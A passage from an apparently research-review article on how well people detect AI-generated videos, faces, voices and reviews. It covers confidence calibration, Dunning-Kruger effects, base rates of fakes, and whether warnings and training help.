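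Before the first video, participants had also rated their general ability to detect deepfakes. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (−0.02 and 0.06), although participants could tell to some extent which of their answers were more likely to be wrong.

### Calibration from four videos

Calibration scores from short tests need more caution. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, 195 adults aged 21 to 40 each judged two real videos and two deepfakes of public figures and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was almost the same for real videos (3.57) and deepfakes (3.56), but they judged 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes correctly. The researchers calculated each person's expected calibration error (ECE) and averaged the results, which gave 0.24 for real videos and 0.32 for deepfakes. They conclude that people's confidence matches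 their accuracy less well when they judge deepfakes.

An expected calibration error (ECE) based on two videos mostly reflects chance. Someone who is 75% sure of both judgements, and has a 75% chance of being right about each, is perfectly calibrated. But they can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, which is always at least 25 points away from their confidence, so their ECE would average 0.28. When the researchers pooled everybody's judgements, the difference in ECE between real videos (0.13) and deepfakes (0.14) nearly vanished.

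The five-point scale adds another problem, because no single way of converting it to percentages is correct. An average rating of 3.57 becomes 71% if each point is worth 20%, 64% if the scale runs from 0 to 100%, and 82% if it runs from 50% to 100%. Overall accuracy was 76%, so these participants could be underconfident by 12 points or overconfident by 6, depending on the conversion. Under any conversion, they felt as sure about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they judged the deepfakes less accurately.

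### The same people on faces and voices

If confidence came mainly from the evidence in each item, it should fall when that evidence is weaker. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues tested this in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026). They asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of each AI-made. The fake faces came from Adobe Firefly, and the fake voices were clones made with ElevenLabs. Each face appeared for 2.75 seconds, and participants could play each voice only once.

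Participants judged 65.5% of the faces correctly but only 54.0% of the voices, with a d′ of 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. Their confidence was no lower for voices, averaging 3.79 out of 5 against 3.74 for faces.

People who were confident about faces also tended to be confident about voices. Confidence about faces accounted for two-thirds of the variance in confidence about voices (R² = 0.66), whereas skill with faces accounted for only 2% of the variance in skill with voices (R² = 0.02). Part of the link in confidence may come from how people habitually use rating scales, but either way a confidence rating of 4 mostly depends on the person giving it.

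A moderate relationship between the two skills could easily have shown up as the weak link observed, because the voice test could barely distinguish skilled listeners from lucky ones. If everyone had guessed on the 40 voices, their d′ scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual figure was 0.45. Average confidence doesn't have this problem, because it varied much more between participants than chance alone would produce.

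For faces, confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 3.83 on right answers and 3.51 on wrong ones, and the type-2 AUROC was 0.59. For voices, the two measures conflict. Average confidence was slightly higher on right answers (3.83 against 3.74), but the AUROC was 0.48, which would mean that people were slightly surer when wrong. Ivory and colleagues emphasise the AUROC and conclude that listeners had worse than no insight. Given the conflict, it is safer to conclude that confidence about voices carried almost no information about accuracy.

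Signal detection theory helps to explain why. In this theory, viewers are sure when an item's impression falls far from their cut-off, and those answers are also the most likely to be right. When real and AI-made items give nearly the same impressions, even a perfectly self-aware viewer can barely tell good guesses from bad ones. An unbiased viewer whose confidence used all the available evidence would reach an AUROC of about 0.64 with a d′ of 0.85, but only about 0.53 with a d′ of 0.20. Ivory and colleagues' participants were therefore not far below the best possible result for either medium.

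### AI-written reviews

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* is an extreme case. Its 288 British participants each judged 50 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. ChatGPT o1 wrote half of the reviews, with instructions to vary its style and make occasional spelling mistakes. Participants were 50.8% accurate. They flagged 35.8% of the AI-written reviews as fake and 34.2% of the real ones, a d′ of about 0.04.

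Participants' confidence averaged 67, but their accuracy was 50.8%, close to guessing, and the researchers call this overconfidence. They also found no correlation between confidence and accuracy, but this was almost inevitable because there was hardly any skill for confidence to track. Scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, and pure guessing on 50 reviews would have produced 7.

Across these studies, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers tends to be larger where people are more accurate.

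| Study | Material | Accuracy | Were people surer when right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postiglione and colleagues | Home videos and face swaps | 78% | Yes, 90% v 77% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Benchmark videos | 74% | Yes, 87% v 74% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | 65% | Yes, 3.83 v 3.51 out of 5 |
| Bray and colleagues | Faces | 62% | Barely, gamma 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices | 54% | Barely, 3.83 v 3.74 out of 5 |
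| *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* | Product reviews | 51% | No link found between confidence and accuracy |

The methods differ too much for the table to establish an exact relationship, but signal detection theory predicts the same pattern. As fakes improve, people are likely to become less accurate and to lose the doubt about their judgements that might have made up for their errors.

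### Deciding when to check

Many people check only the things that look suspicious, but they often feel no doubt about their mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues' viewers, whose confidence was the most informative in the table, would have missed about three-quarters of their own errors if they had checked only the videos they felt unsure about. For Bray and colleagues' unaided participants, checking the answers they felt least sure about would have caught barely more mistakes than checking the same number at random.

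Overconfidence in "real" verdicts is a particular problem because people who think something is real have no reason to look further. Postiglione and colleagues suggest that more scepticism about authenticity might help when the stakes are high. In ordinary browsing this could backfire, since calibration depends on how common fakes are. Viewers in the study by Köbis and colleagues caught about 40% of fakes and recognised 75% of real videos. At those rates, if half the videos are fake, 56% of "real" verdicts are correct, so a viewer who is 80% sure is far too confident. If only one video in ten is fake, 92% of "real" verdicts are correct and the same viewer is not confident enough. But only 15% of "fake" verdicts are then correct, so a viewer who feels sure of having spotted a fake will usually be wrong.

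People don't know what share of the items they encounter are fake, so their confidence doesn't adjust to it. The possible consequences of a fake are therefore a better reason to check an item than how fake it looks. For example, a voice message asking for money is worth a call back even when the listener is certain who is speaking.

Combining several people's judgements can help when one person's confidence is a poor guide. Each video in Postiglione and colleagues' experiment had about six viewers, and combining their ratings raised accuracy from 74% to 89% on the benchmark and from 78% to 93% on the home videos. Confident errors fell from 19% to 1.9% on the benchmark and from 17% to 1.0% on the home videos. The viewers worked separately, and the researchers gave more weight to those who had done better on other videos, which requires knowing the correct answers for those videos. Friends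 discussing a clip in a group chat see each other's opinions before they decide, so they are likely to share more mistakes.

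## Why self-ratings and performance differ

People's experience with AI-made content may mislead them about how well they can spot it. The tests can also create a gap between self-ratings and performance, even when people judge themselves sensibly.

### Mistakes that nobody points out

People often never find out about the fakes that fooled them, so they can overestimate how many they catch. Suppose someone sees 100 AI-made videos, recognises 50, and later learns from friends or the news that 5 of the others were AI-made. They remember 50 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 91%, although they caught only half. Wrongly dismissing a real video as AI-made raises this rate further, because they remember it as another fake they caught.

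Research on other skills suggests that feedback helps people judge themselves. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined many earlier meta-analyses and found that self-evaluations were more accurate for familiar tasks with objective measures of success. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Not Always as Capable as You Think*, people get concrete feedback on their language skills because listeners either understand them or don't. They seldom get feedback on their nonverbal skills, which may leave them with unrealistic views of those skills. Whether a piece of media is AI-generated has an objectively right answer, but people rarely learn it in daily life.

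The evidence from detection tests is mixed. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of AI tools overrated themselves more than others did, which would happen if exposure added to their remembered successes faster than it improved their skill. But participants expected to score 62% on average, which was accurate, and people relying on a memory of 50 successes and 5 failures would have expected a much higher score.

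Missing feedback may better explain why the same participants ranked themselves too high against other people. People often see others' mistakes without learning of their own. Dozier describes an AI-made video of animals bouncing on a trampoline that fooled many viewers and had 244 million views on TikTok. Anyone who reads the comments under such a video learns that other people fell for it. This is only a possible explanation, because Xue and colleagues did not ask participants why they ranked themselves so high.

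Missing feedback may not be the main reason self-ratings and performance differ, because supplying it does not always bring them into line. Moore and Healy showed participants the correct answers and their own score after each of 18 trivia quizzes, but participants did not get better overall at estimating their scores. The difficulty changed from quiz to quiz, so one score was a poor guide to the next.

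*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, of whom 36 failed. Before watching a video of their performance, only 3 of the 36 realised they had failed, and only 17 did afterwards. People can watch their own mistakes without recognising them. Being told the right answers may not make self-ratings accurate either, since viewers in *Unmasking Illusions* were overconfident despite seeing every answer.

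### Crude fakes

Dozier suggests that "AI slop", meaning videos made for entertainment and clicks, gives people the false impression that AI video is easy to identify. His examples include a dating series with humanoid fruit and a video of Vladimir Putin doing handsprings in a leotard. In YouGov's polls, self-ratings rose more for video than for any other medium between March 2024 and August 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. But the rise could also mean that more people had seen any AI video. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study expected to misjudge almost four clips in ten, so they didn't think fakes were obvious.

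Dozier's idea is untested. Researchers could test it by showing crude AI videos to one randomly chosen group and realistic ones to another, then asking both groups how well they think they can spot AI video.

A high self-rating could also be correct if most of the AI videos in someone's feed are crude. "I can usually tell" is then true of that feed, even if the person would do badly on an experimenter's selection. Moore and Healy discuss a similar argument about general-knowledge questions. Some psychologists hold that people seem overconfident because researchers pick unusually hard questions, and overconfidence does shrink when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar set. Bray and colleagues make a similar objection to the deepfakes that Köbis and colleagues chose.

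### Outdated cues

Early image generators often drew hands with too many fingers, and many social media users in CNET's survey still looked for such errors. When a generator stops making an error, people who look for it may take its absence as a sign that the picture is real.

Dunning describes a finding from financial questions that would explain why following a rule can lead to misplaced confidence. When people are asked how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some answer £200 because they assume the money grows by £5 every year. The correct answer is about £265. These people are quite confident because they are applying a rule, whereas people without a rule are more aware that they don't know. A viewer who believes that AI gets hands wrong also has a rule, and will feel sure that a portrait with five fingers on each hand is real.

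Kim and colleagues tested which cues were associated with accuracy on portraits from July 2025. After the test, participants ticked on a checklist which of nine visual cues they had used. Among 1,465 people, the researchers compared the accuracy of those who ticked each cue with that of those who didn't, adjusting for age, sex and device.

| Cue | Share of participants who ticked it | Link with accuracy |
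|---|---|---|
| Painting-like appearance | 69% | None reliable |
| Skin texture | 65% | 3.8 points higher |
| Eyes | 43% | Lower |
| Abnormal text | Not stated | Lower |

Texture was the only one of the nine cues associated with higher accuracy. This supports the idea that people rely on cues that don't help, but it doesn't show that relying on them raises self-ratings. It also provides little evidence about which cues would work on other material or newer generators.

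Checklists also record what people think they looked at, which may not be what influenced them. Kim and colleagues found that when AI models mentioned overly smooth skin in explaining their verdicts on the same portraits, the models were 24 points more accurate than usual on AI-made images but 78 points less accurate on real photographs. Models that had judged a portrait to be AI-made described its skin as smooth whether or not the judgment was correct. People may also describe features to fit a verdict they have already reached, and 49% of participants said they relied partly on feeling or intuition.

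### Hard and easy tests

Moore and Healy's explanation for why people overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones doesn't require vanity. People finish a quiz with a rough sense of how it went. Because they know this sense is unreliable, they adjust it towards the score they expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × score suggested by how the quiz went

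The weight on a person's prior expectation, w, is between 0 and 1, and is larger when their sense of how the quiz went is less reliable. Suppose someone expected to score 5 out of 10, w is 0.3, and their sense of how the quiz went is right on average. They will then, on average, overestimate a score of 1 as 2.2 and underestimate a score of 9 as 7.8.

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 people, each of whom took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. On hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 on average and thought they had scored 1.50. On easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. On medium quizzes, their average estimate was almost exactly right.

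Xue and colleagues' data show a similar pattern for AI video. Their clips covered three topics, with AI-made and human-made versions of each. The table sorts these six kinds of clip from hardest to easiest.

| Clips | Judged correctly | Average certainty | Certainty minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, AI-made | 54.2% | 63.0% | +8.8 |
| Health, human-made | 61.0% | 63.0% | +2.0 |
| Environment, human-made | 61.3% | 61.1% | −0.2 |
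| Entertainment, AI-made | 63.7% | 66.2% | +2.5 |
| Health, AI-made | 66.6% | 66.9% | +0.3 |
| Entertainment, human-made | 68.1% | 62.0% | −6.0 |

Participants were overconfident about the hardest clips and underconfident about the easiest. Their accuracy varied by 14 points between kinds of clip, but their confidence by only 6. Each kind had seven clips, too few to show that environmental videos are hard to judge in general.

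Across experiments, the gap between self-ratings and performance also tends to be larger on harder material. It was about 16 points for AI-written reviews but about 9 for Postiglione and colleagues' home videos, which people judged much more accurately. Difficulty is only part of the explanation, since a gap remained even on the easier videos. But as generators improve and detection gets harder, self-ratings that used to be accurate or too low can become too high, even if people keep rating themselves the same.

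The theory concerns what people conclude after a task, so it doesn't account for the overplacement among Xue and colleagues' participants, who ranked themselves before seeing any clips. Their overplacement must come from beliefs they already held about themselves and others.

### Luck in short tests

A test score combines skill with luck, and luck weakens any correlation between scores and self-ratings. The estimate that luck accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance in Xue and colleagues' scores follows from the number of clips, 18, the average accuracy, 0.6248, and the standard deviation of people's scores, 0.1369. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, can be split into a part due to luck and a part due to skill:

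variance due to luck = 0.6248 × (1 − 0.6248) ÷ 18 = 0.0130

observed variance = 0.1369² = 0.0187

share due to luck = 0.0130 ÷ 0.0187 = 0.695

share due to skill = 1 − 0.695 = 0.305

highest possible correlation = √0.305 = 0.55

By a standard result, the correlation between test scores and true skill is the square root of the share of score variance due to skill. Even people who knew their own skill perfectly would therefore show a correlation of only about 0.55 between self-ratings and scores. Rounding the inputs to 0.62 and 0.14 gives 0.58 instead.

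The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Equal clips.** The formula treats all clips as equally difficult. They weren't, but each participant saw a random selection, which adds luck of its own. Allowing for both changes the estimate of luck by less than 5%.
- **Equal skill.** The formula also uses one average accuracy for everybody. Allowing for differences in skill lowers the share due to luck to about 68% and raises the ceiling to 0.57.
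- **Precise self-ratings.** A single survey question is a noisy measure too. If 70% of the variance in self-ratings were genuine, the ceiling would fall from 0.55 to 0.46.
- **Self-ratings independent of luck.** This holds for ratings that people give before a test. Afterwards, they may know that they drew easy clips, and their ratings could then follow their luck as well as their skill.

Luck partly explains why self-ratings and performance are only weakly related in Xue and colleagues' data, but it doesn't explain most of the gap. Even after correcting for luck, the correlation is only about 0.23, while perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation of 1. A test would need roughly 160 clips for skill to account for 80% of the variance in scores.

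Luck affects scores less on easier tests, where people get most answers right. In Kim and colleagues' data, participants in their twenties averaged 88.5% on 20 portraits, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck accounts for about half the variance in their scores, so the correlation between self-ratings and scores could be at most about 0.7.

### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

The Dunning–Kruger effect is named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. In a 1999 study, they tested students on humour, logic and grammar, divided them into four groups by score, and plotted each group's average self-rating. As in Xue and colleagues' data, the lowest-scoring group overrated itself most and the top group underrated itself. They concluded that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice that they lack it.

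Random numbers can produce a plot like Kruger and Dunning's. An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, describes a simulation of 1,154 fictional people with random test scores and random self-rankings. The bottom quarter of scorers outperforms 12.5% of people on average but ranks itself around the 50th percentile, so it seems very overconfident. The top quarter outperforms 87.5% and also ranks itself around the 50th, so it seems modest. If people also tend to rate themselves above the middle, the bottom group's error grows and the top group's shrinks, which makes the plot look even more like Kruger and Dunning's.

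Xue and colleagues' results are close to what would happen if self-rankings were unrelated to scores. Every group would then place itself, on average, at about the 63rd percentile, which was the average for all participants.

| Clips judged correctly | Observed overplacement | Overplacement if self-rankings were unrelated to scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | +47 | +50 |
| 10–11 | +21 | +23 |
| 12–13 | −1 | −4 |
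| 14–18 | −23 | −27 |

The lowest-scoring group overestimated its rank slightly less than it would have if self-rankings were random. The plot therefore shows that self-rankings barely follow scores, which the correlation had already shown. It gives no evidence that the least skilled people are unusually unaware of their limits.

Expected scores can also exaggerate overconfidence. The lowest-scoring group got 45% right, which is worse than guessing. Someone in that group who knew they couldn't tell AI video from real footage would sensibly predict 50%, and would still look overconfident.

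The limits of a scale can create the pattern too. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022), 665 economics students predicted their exam grades out of 100. A student heading for 95 can't overestimate by more than 5 points but can underestimate by far more, and the reverse holds near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that random errors and these limits can explain the pattern without psychology. However, their model came very close to the smoothed data only when they more than doubled the random errors, from about 13 points to 30, and errors that large are a sign of poor self-knowledge.

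Dunning similarly argues that low scorers still overrate themselves whatever the cause, and that the effect persists when tested more carefully. Feld and colleagues (2017) sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, so that bad luck on the exam could not put someone in the lowest group. The pattern weakened somewhat but remained.

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) tested whether low scorers are also worse at recognising their errors. About 3,500 people answered 20 grammar questions, about 3,500 answered 20 logic questions, and all then estimated their scores. The researchers compared two models of how people make these estimates. In both, people combine prior beliefs about their ability with a sometimes mistaken impression of whether each answer was right. One model gives everyone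 the same chance of misjudging an answer, while the other lets that chance depend on their score.

The second model fitted better on both tests. For grammar, people's chance of misjudging their own answers fell from 45% for someone with no correct answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 50% to 35%. The evidence for a difference is strong because the samples were large, but the second model reduced the squared prediction errors by only 1% to 2%.

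Low scorers may have less information for judging whether their answers are right. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured people's confidence while they solved visual reasoning puzzles. Low scorers' confidence was a weaker guide to which answers were right, but they used the information they had as efficiently as everyone else. Signal detection theory predicts the same for people who are poor at spotting AI-made media.

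In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) used a split test that could settle the question for AI-made media. They asked 500 people to judge 140 news headlines and rate their confidence in each answer. When they used the same answers to sort people by skill and to measure their insight, the least accurate quarter seemed to have the most insight. When they sorted people on odd-numbered headlines and measured insight on even-numbered ones, or the reverse, the difference disappeared. Xue and colleagues' data would allow a similar check, by sorting people on half the clips and comparing their expectations with their results on the other half.

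### Self-knowledge about other abilities

People have limited knowledge of their own abilities in most areas. Zell and Krizan found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-evaluations and performance, with individual meta-analyses ranging from 0.09 to 0.63. A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found 0.32. For AI-made media, the correlation was 0.13 in Xue and colleagues' video test and 0.38 in the portrait data. Many of the tests in the meta-analyses were also imperfect, so the uncorrected 0.13 is a fairer comparison than a corrected figure. On this evidence, people are not clearly worse at judging their ability to detect AI-made media than at judging their other abilities.

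Judging false news may be the closest comparison to spotting AI-generated media, since in both cases people have to decide whether to believe what they see online and seldom learn that they were wrong. Lyons and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to rate headlines and then to compare their ability to recognise made-up news with other people's. Dobbs and colleagues report that three in four participants in that study overrated themselves, and that perceived and actual ability were only weakly correlated (0.08 and 0.10).

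Dobbs and colleagues' own participants seemed to know themselves much better. They judged about 80% of headlines correctly, and their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers 86% as efficiently as their skill allowed. The researchers suggest the difference arose because they asked about confidence after every headline, without asking participants to compare themselves with the public, and because their headlines were relatively easy.

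Other studies of news support both reasons. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, people with high general confidence, measured with an unrelated visual task, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. However, people were more accurate on the headlines they felt surer about. In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, which used deliberately unclear headlines, answers that people felt sure about were no more likely to be right than the rest.

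## Detection without prompting, and whether warnings and training help

In almost every experiment described so far, about half of the items were fake, and participants knew that some were. In daily life, people watch a video for what it shows, without being warned about fakes or asked where it came from, and fakes may be rare. They also have context that experimenters usually remove, including their own sense of whether the story is plausible. Test scores could therefore overestimate or underestimate everyday detection, as Somoray and Miller (2023) acknowledge in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*.

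Looking for fakes is also a different activity from watching. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked people's gaze while they followed a video's content and while they tried to work out which videos were real. Gaze varied with the detection strategies people described afterwards. Someone who is only following the action may never look at the part of the picture that would reveal a fake.

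### What a "fake" verdict is worth when fakes are rare

Suppose a viewer catches 55% of fakes and wrongly flags 32% of real items, which is close to the average performance that the main meta-analysis implies. If one item in 100 is fake, then out of 10,000 items the viewer flags 55 of the 100 fakes and 3,168 of the 9,900 real items. Only about 1.7% of the 3,223 flagged items are fake.

The general formula, with h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the prevalence, is:

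share of flagged items that are fake = (h × p) ÷ [h × p + f × (1 − p)]

| Prevalence of fakes | Flagged items that are fake | Items accepted as real that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 10% | 16% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.07% |

When the viewer flags an item, the odds that it is fake rise by a factor of h ÷ f, which is 1.7 here, so very low odds remain very low. For half of the flagged items to be fake at a prevalence of 1%, the viewer would have to flag fewer than six of every 1,000 real items, instead of 320.

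Context can change the odds that a video is fake much more than a close look does. A video of a celebrity recommending an investment scheme is far more likely to be fake than a video of a neighbour's dog. If half of such celebrity videos are fake, the same "fake" verdict is right 63% of the time.

These figures assume that the viewer's error rates stay the same at any prevalence, but people who expect few fakes would probably say "fake" less often. A viewer with the same d′ (0.59) who flags only 5% of real items would catch about 15% of fakes. At a prevalence of 1%, only 3% of the items that viewer flagged would be fake.

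### Noticing a deepfake without a warning

Andrew Lewis and three colleagues recruited 1,093 British adults through an online survey marketplace for *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), which tested people with and without a warning. Everyone watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise, to get used to his looks and voice, and then five more clips of him. A control group of 361 people saw five genuine clips. An unwarned group of 354 saw four of those clips and, in fourth place, a deepfake of Cruise by the visual effects artist Chris Ume. The researchers excluded 13 people who had already seen the deepfake.

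Neither group heard anything about deepfakes beforehand. After the last clip, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. In the control group, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% in the unwarned group. With groups of this size, the comparison could miss an increase of about five points by chance, but not a large one.

Participants who answered yes also said which clip had stood out to them. In both groups they most often chose the second clip, which was genuine. In the unwarned group the deepfake was the next most common choice, so a few people may have noticed it.

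People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, and the likelihood rose by 5.3 points for every ten years younger a participant was. But younger people and those who knew about deepfakes also reported more oddities than other participants when every clip was genuine. Their extra suspicion did not reliably help them spot deepfakes, although the data can't rule out a modest benefit for people who already knew about them.

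The experiment used one skilfully made deepfake of a famous man saying nothing surprising. Viewers might have noticed a clumsier or more outrageous fake. However, asking them whether anything was out of the ordinary is itself a mild prompt, which people don't get after watching a video on social media.

Evidence from real platforms mostly concerns people who already doubt what they see. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people judge suspected AI media together. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* cites X users asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true as a sign of concern about deception. Neither source covers fakes that nobody questioned.

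### What happened after a warning

Lewis and colleagues showed a warned group of 365 people the same five clips as the unwarned group. Before watching, they read a short explanation of deepfakes and learned that at least one clip was a deepfake. Afterwards they selected the clip or clips they believed were fake, and just 21.6% chose only the deepfake.

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all five clips, so that figure doesn't necessarily mean participants were guessing, even though someone who picked one clip at random would be right 20% of the time. If each judgement were independent, someone who judged 74% of individual clips correctly would get all five right about 22% of the time. Among participants who selected a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, roughly twice what guessing would produce, though most chose a genuine clip.

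Stated confidence did not predict detection. Among people who reported high confidence in their ability, 23.1% identified the deepfake, compared with 20.9% of those with medium confidence and 22.2% of those with low confidence. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a ten-point difference, but there is no sign of one. Familiarity with Cruise, skill with social media and prior knowledge of deepfakes made no reliable difference either.

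Another 45% of the warned group selected more than one clip, so they rejected at least one genuine video. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have spread suspicion to authentic material. Their experiment can't establish this because they asked the unwarned group a different question. The warning also said "at least one", so choosing two clips was a sensible response.

Better evidence on that point comes from an earlier experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022). A general warning that deepfakes exist made people more likely to disbelieve the clips shown with it, whether these were real or fake. Research on written misinformation has found that general warnings also make people more likely to disbelieve true headlines, and that specific warnings do so to a lesser extent. Labeling a particular video as fake may therefore cast less doubt on real videos than reminding users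 to be careful. The label works only if users trust whoever applied it, since most people can't confirm it by looking.

### Suspicion without skill

A warning could lower c without changing d′. If it led the viewer in the worked example to flag 45% of real items instead of 32%, the hit rate would rise from 55% to 68% at the same d′. In 10,000 items with 100 fakes, the viewer would catch 13 more fakes and wrongly flag 1,287 more real items, about 100 for every extra fake caught.

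Participants in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) already tended to assume that videos were AI-made. They watched 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos of historical footage, film and media content, and natural environments, and were 60% accurate. They often mistook the environmental clips for AI. In most other tests with separate results for real and fake items, people leaned towards "real". The choice of clips may explain part of the difference, since spectacular footage of nature can look artificial.

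General suspicion also does harm that accuracy scores don't measure. When the public already doubts what it sees, people caught in a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as a deepfake, which legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

### More skill or more suspicion

Efforts to improve detection have had some success on average. The main meta-analysis also pooled 15 results from studies that used methods such as feedback, help from AI, or caricature, which exaggerates the signs of manipulation. According to *As good as chance*, participants in these studies caught 65.1% of fakes (95% confidence interval 55.2% to 74.5%), compared with 55.5% across all studies.

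The ten-point difference comes from separate experiments with different fakes, and the two intervals overlap. It also reflects only hit rates, which could rise because viewers became more suspicious. If viewers started out flagging 34% of real items as fake, a shift in c alone would raise their hit rate from 55.5% to 65.1% and their false-alarm rate to about 44%.

### Lists of cues

Somoray and Miller gave about half of their 454 participants ten tips from the MIT Media Lab for spotting deepfakes, such as checking whether the skin on the cheeks and forehead looked too smooth or too wrinkly. Everyone then judged ten real videos and ten deepfakes, which the researchers had picked from those that earlier raters found difficult.

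The tips made almost no difference. People who read them scored 61%, and people who didn't scored 60%. Allowing for chance, the true benefit is unlikely to exceed about four points. Neither group leaned towards answering "real" or "fake", so the tips didn't make people more suspicious. Somoray and Miller told all participants that exactly half of the videos were deepfakes, and they had to answer a question about this correctly before starting, which may have kept their answers balanced.

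They suggest that motivated viewers may already examine faces closely without instruction, or that tips may work only when people can practise using them. Some people also posted tips in the comments under the recruitment advertisement on Reddit and Facebook, so part of the control group may have read similar advice.

Written guidance helped people detect deepfake images in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025). Both a textual and a visual version raised detection above that of a control group, and neither made people worse at recognising real images. The guidance therefore seems to have improved people's ability to tell the two apart.

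Adding practice to a list of cues also helps, but it doesn't always make people good at detection. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave participants about five minutes of training. They showed them faces with visible errors, such as a single middle tooth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten faces and learned after each whether they were right. Separate groups took the test with and without training.

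Untrained ordinary viewers caught 31% of the synthetic faces, and trained ones caught 51%. More than half of that rise came from a change in response bias (c) from 0.34 to 0.00, so trained viewers no longer leaned towards answering "real". Their sensitivity (d′) rose from −0.49 to −0.07, so training removed the hyperrealism effect but left them near chance. Super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it.

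Gray and colleagues tested other people on pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and confirmed that part of the gain from training was skill. Ordinary viewers chose correctly 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, still no better than chance. Super-recognisers improved from 54% to 64%.

### Examples and feedback

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested whether a few examples are enough to improve detection. They divided 192 people into two groups, one for images of everyday life and one for subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Each person judged 120 images. A third were in their original form, a third had passed through messaging and social media apps several times, and the rest were printouts or screens that someone had scanned or photographed. Participants then viewed two more images in each of these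 conditions and took the test again.

Accuracy rose from 42.1% to 55.9% on AI-made images and from 77.5% to 81.9% on real ones. Because both improved, sensitivity (d′) nearly doubled, from about 0.56 to 1.06, while the bias toward answering "real" (c) fell only from 0.48 to 0.38. On average, detection of AI-made images improved by 7 percentage points for originals and 19 points for images that had passed through apps. Participants may have learned mostly to look past compression and poor copies, which is useful because people often see images in that state.

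Li and colleagues had no control group, so practice could explain some of the gain. People may also have remembered images. The study used 240 test images in total, and the two groups saw different subjects, which suggests that each person judged the same 120 images twice.

At the end of the study, Li and colleagues asked participants which way they leaned when they couldn't decide. In the everyday group, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of the group that saw war and disasters. The researchers call this a crisis of trust, but participants' answers in the first test don't fit that description well. The war and disasters group called only 28% of the images AI-made, compared with 36% in the everyday group, although half were. People seem to have felt more suspicious than they acted, perhaps because the question was only about images they were undecided on.

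In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, participants judged the same videos again after seeing the correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on FakeAVCeleb and 8.6 points on videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The share of fakes they missed fell from 49% to 39% on one collection and from 53% to 39% on the other, while false alarms stayed at about a quarter.

The researchers say that their measures can't separate better discrimination from a greater readiness to answer "fake". A rough estimate from the group averages suggests that both increased. Discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.72 to 0.95 on FakeAVCeleb and from 0.51 to 0.96 on the other collection. The response criterion (c), which is lower when people are readier to answer "fake", fell by about 0.15 on each.

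People had already seen the answers for these videos, so whatever they learned may not apply to others. They also remembered those answers poorly. They corrected only 44% of their first-round errors on FakeAVCeleb and 51% on the other collection, and they changed 18% and 20% of their right answers to wrong ones. Practice without new material or instruction does little in other experiments too. People who played Pavão's image quiz several times showed limited improvement.

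### Training on the overall look of a face

Two recent programmes for faces don't rely on rendering errors. Instead, they use the averageness that makes many StyleGAN faces hyperreal.

*Researchers help people detect AI faces* (University of Southampton, 2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute training programme developed by psychologists at the university. Trainees learn that proportionate, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be AI-made and that memorable ones are more likely to be real. They also learn to look for highly polished images and to ignore unhelpful features such as smooth skin and smiling.

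*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people in total. One compared the same people before and after training, and the others included a control task. Untrained participants always scored below chance at telling real faces from faces generated by StyleGAN2, while trained participants always scored above it. Tina Seabrooke, who co-led the study, says that hit rates rose and false alarms fell, so the trainees did not simply become more sceptical.

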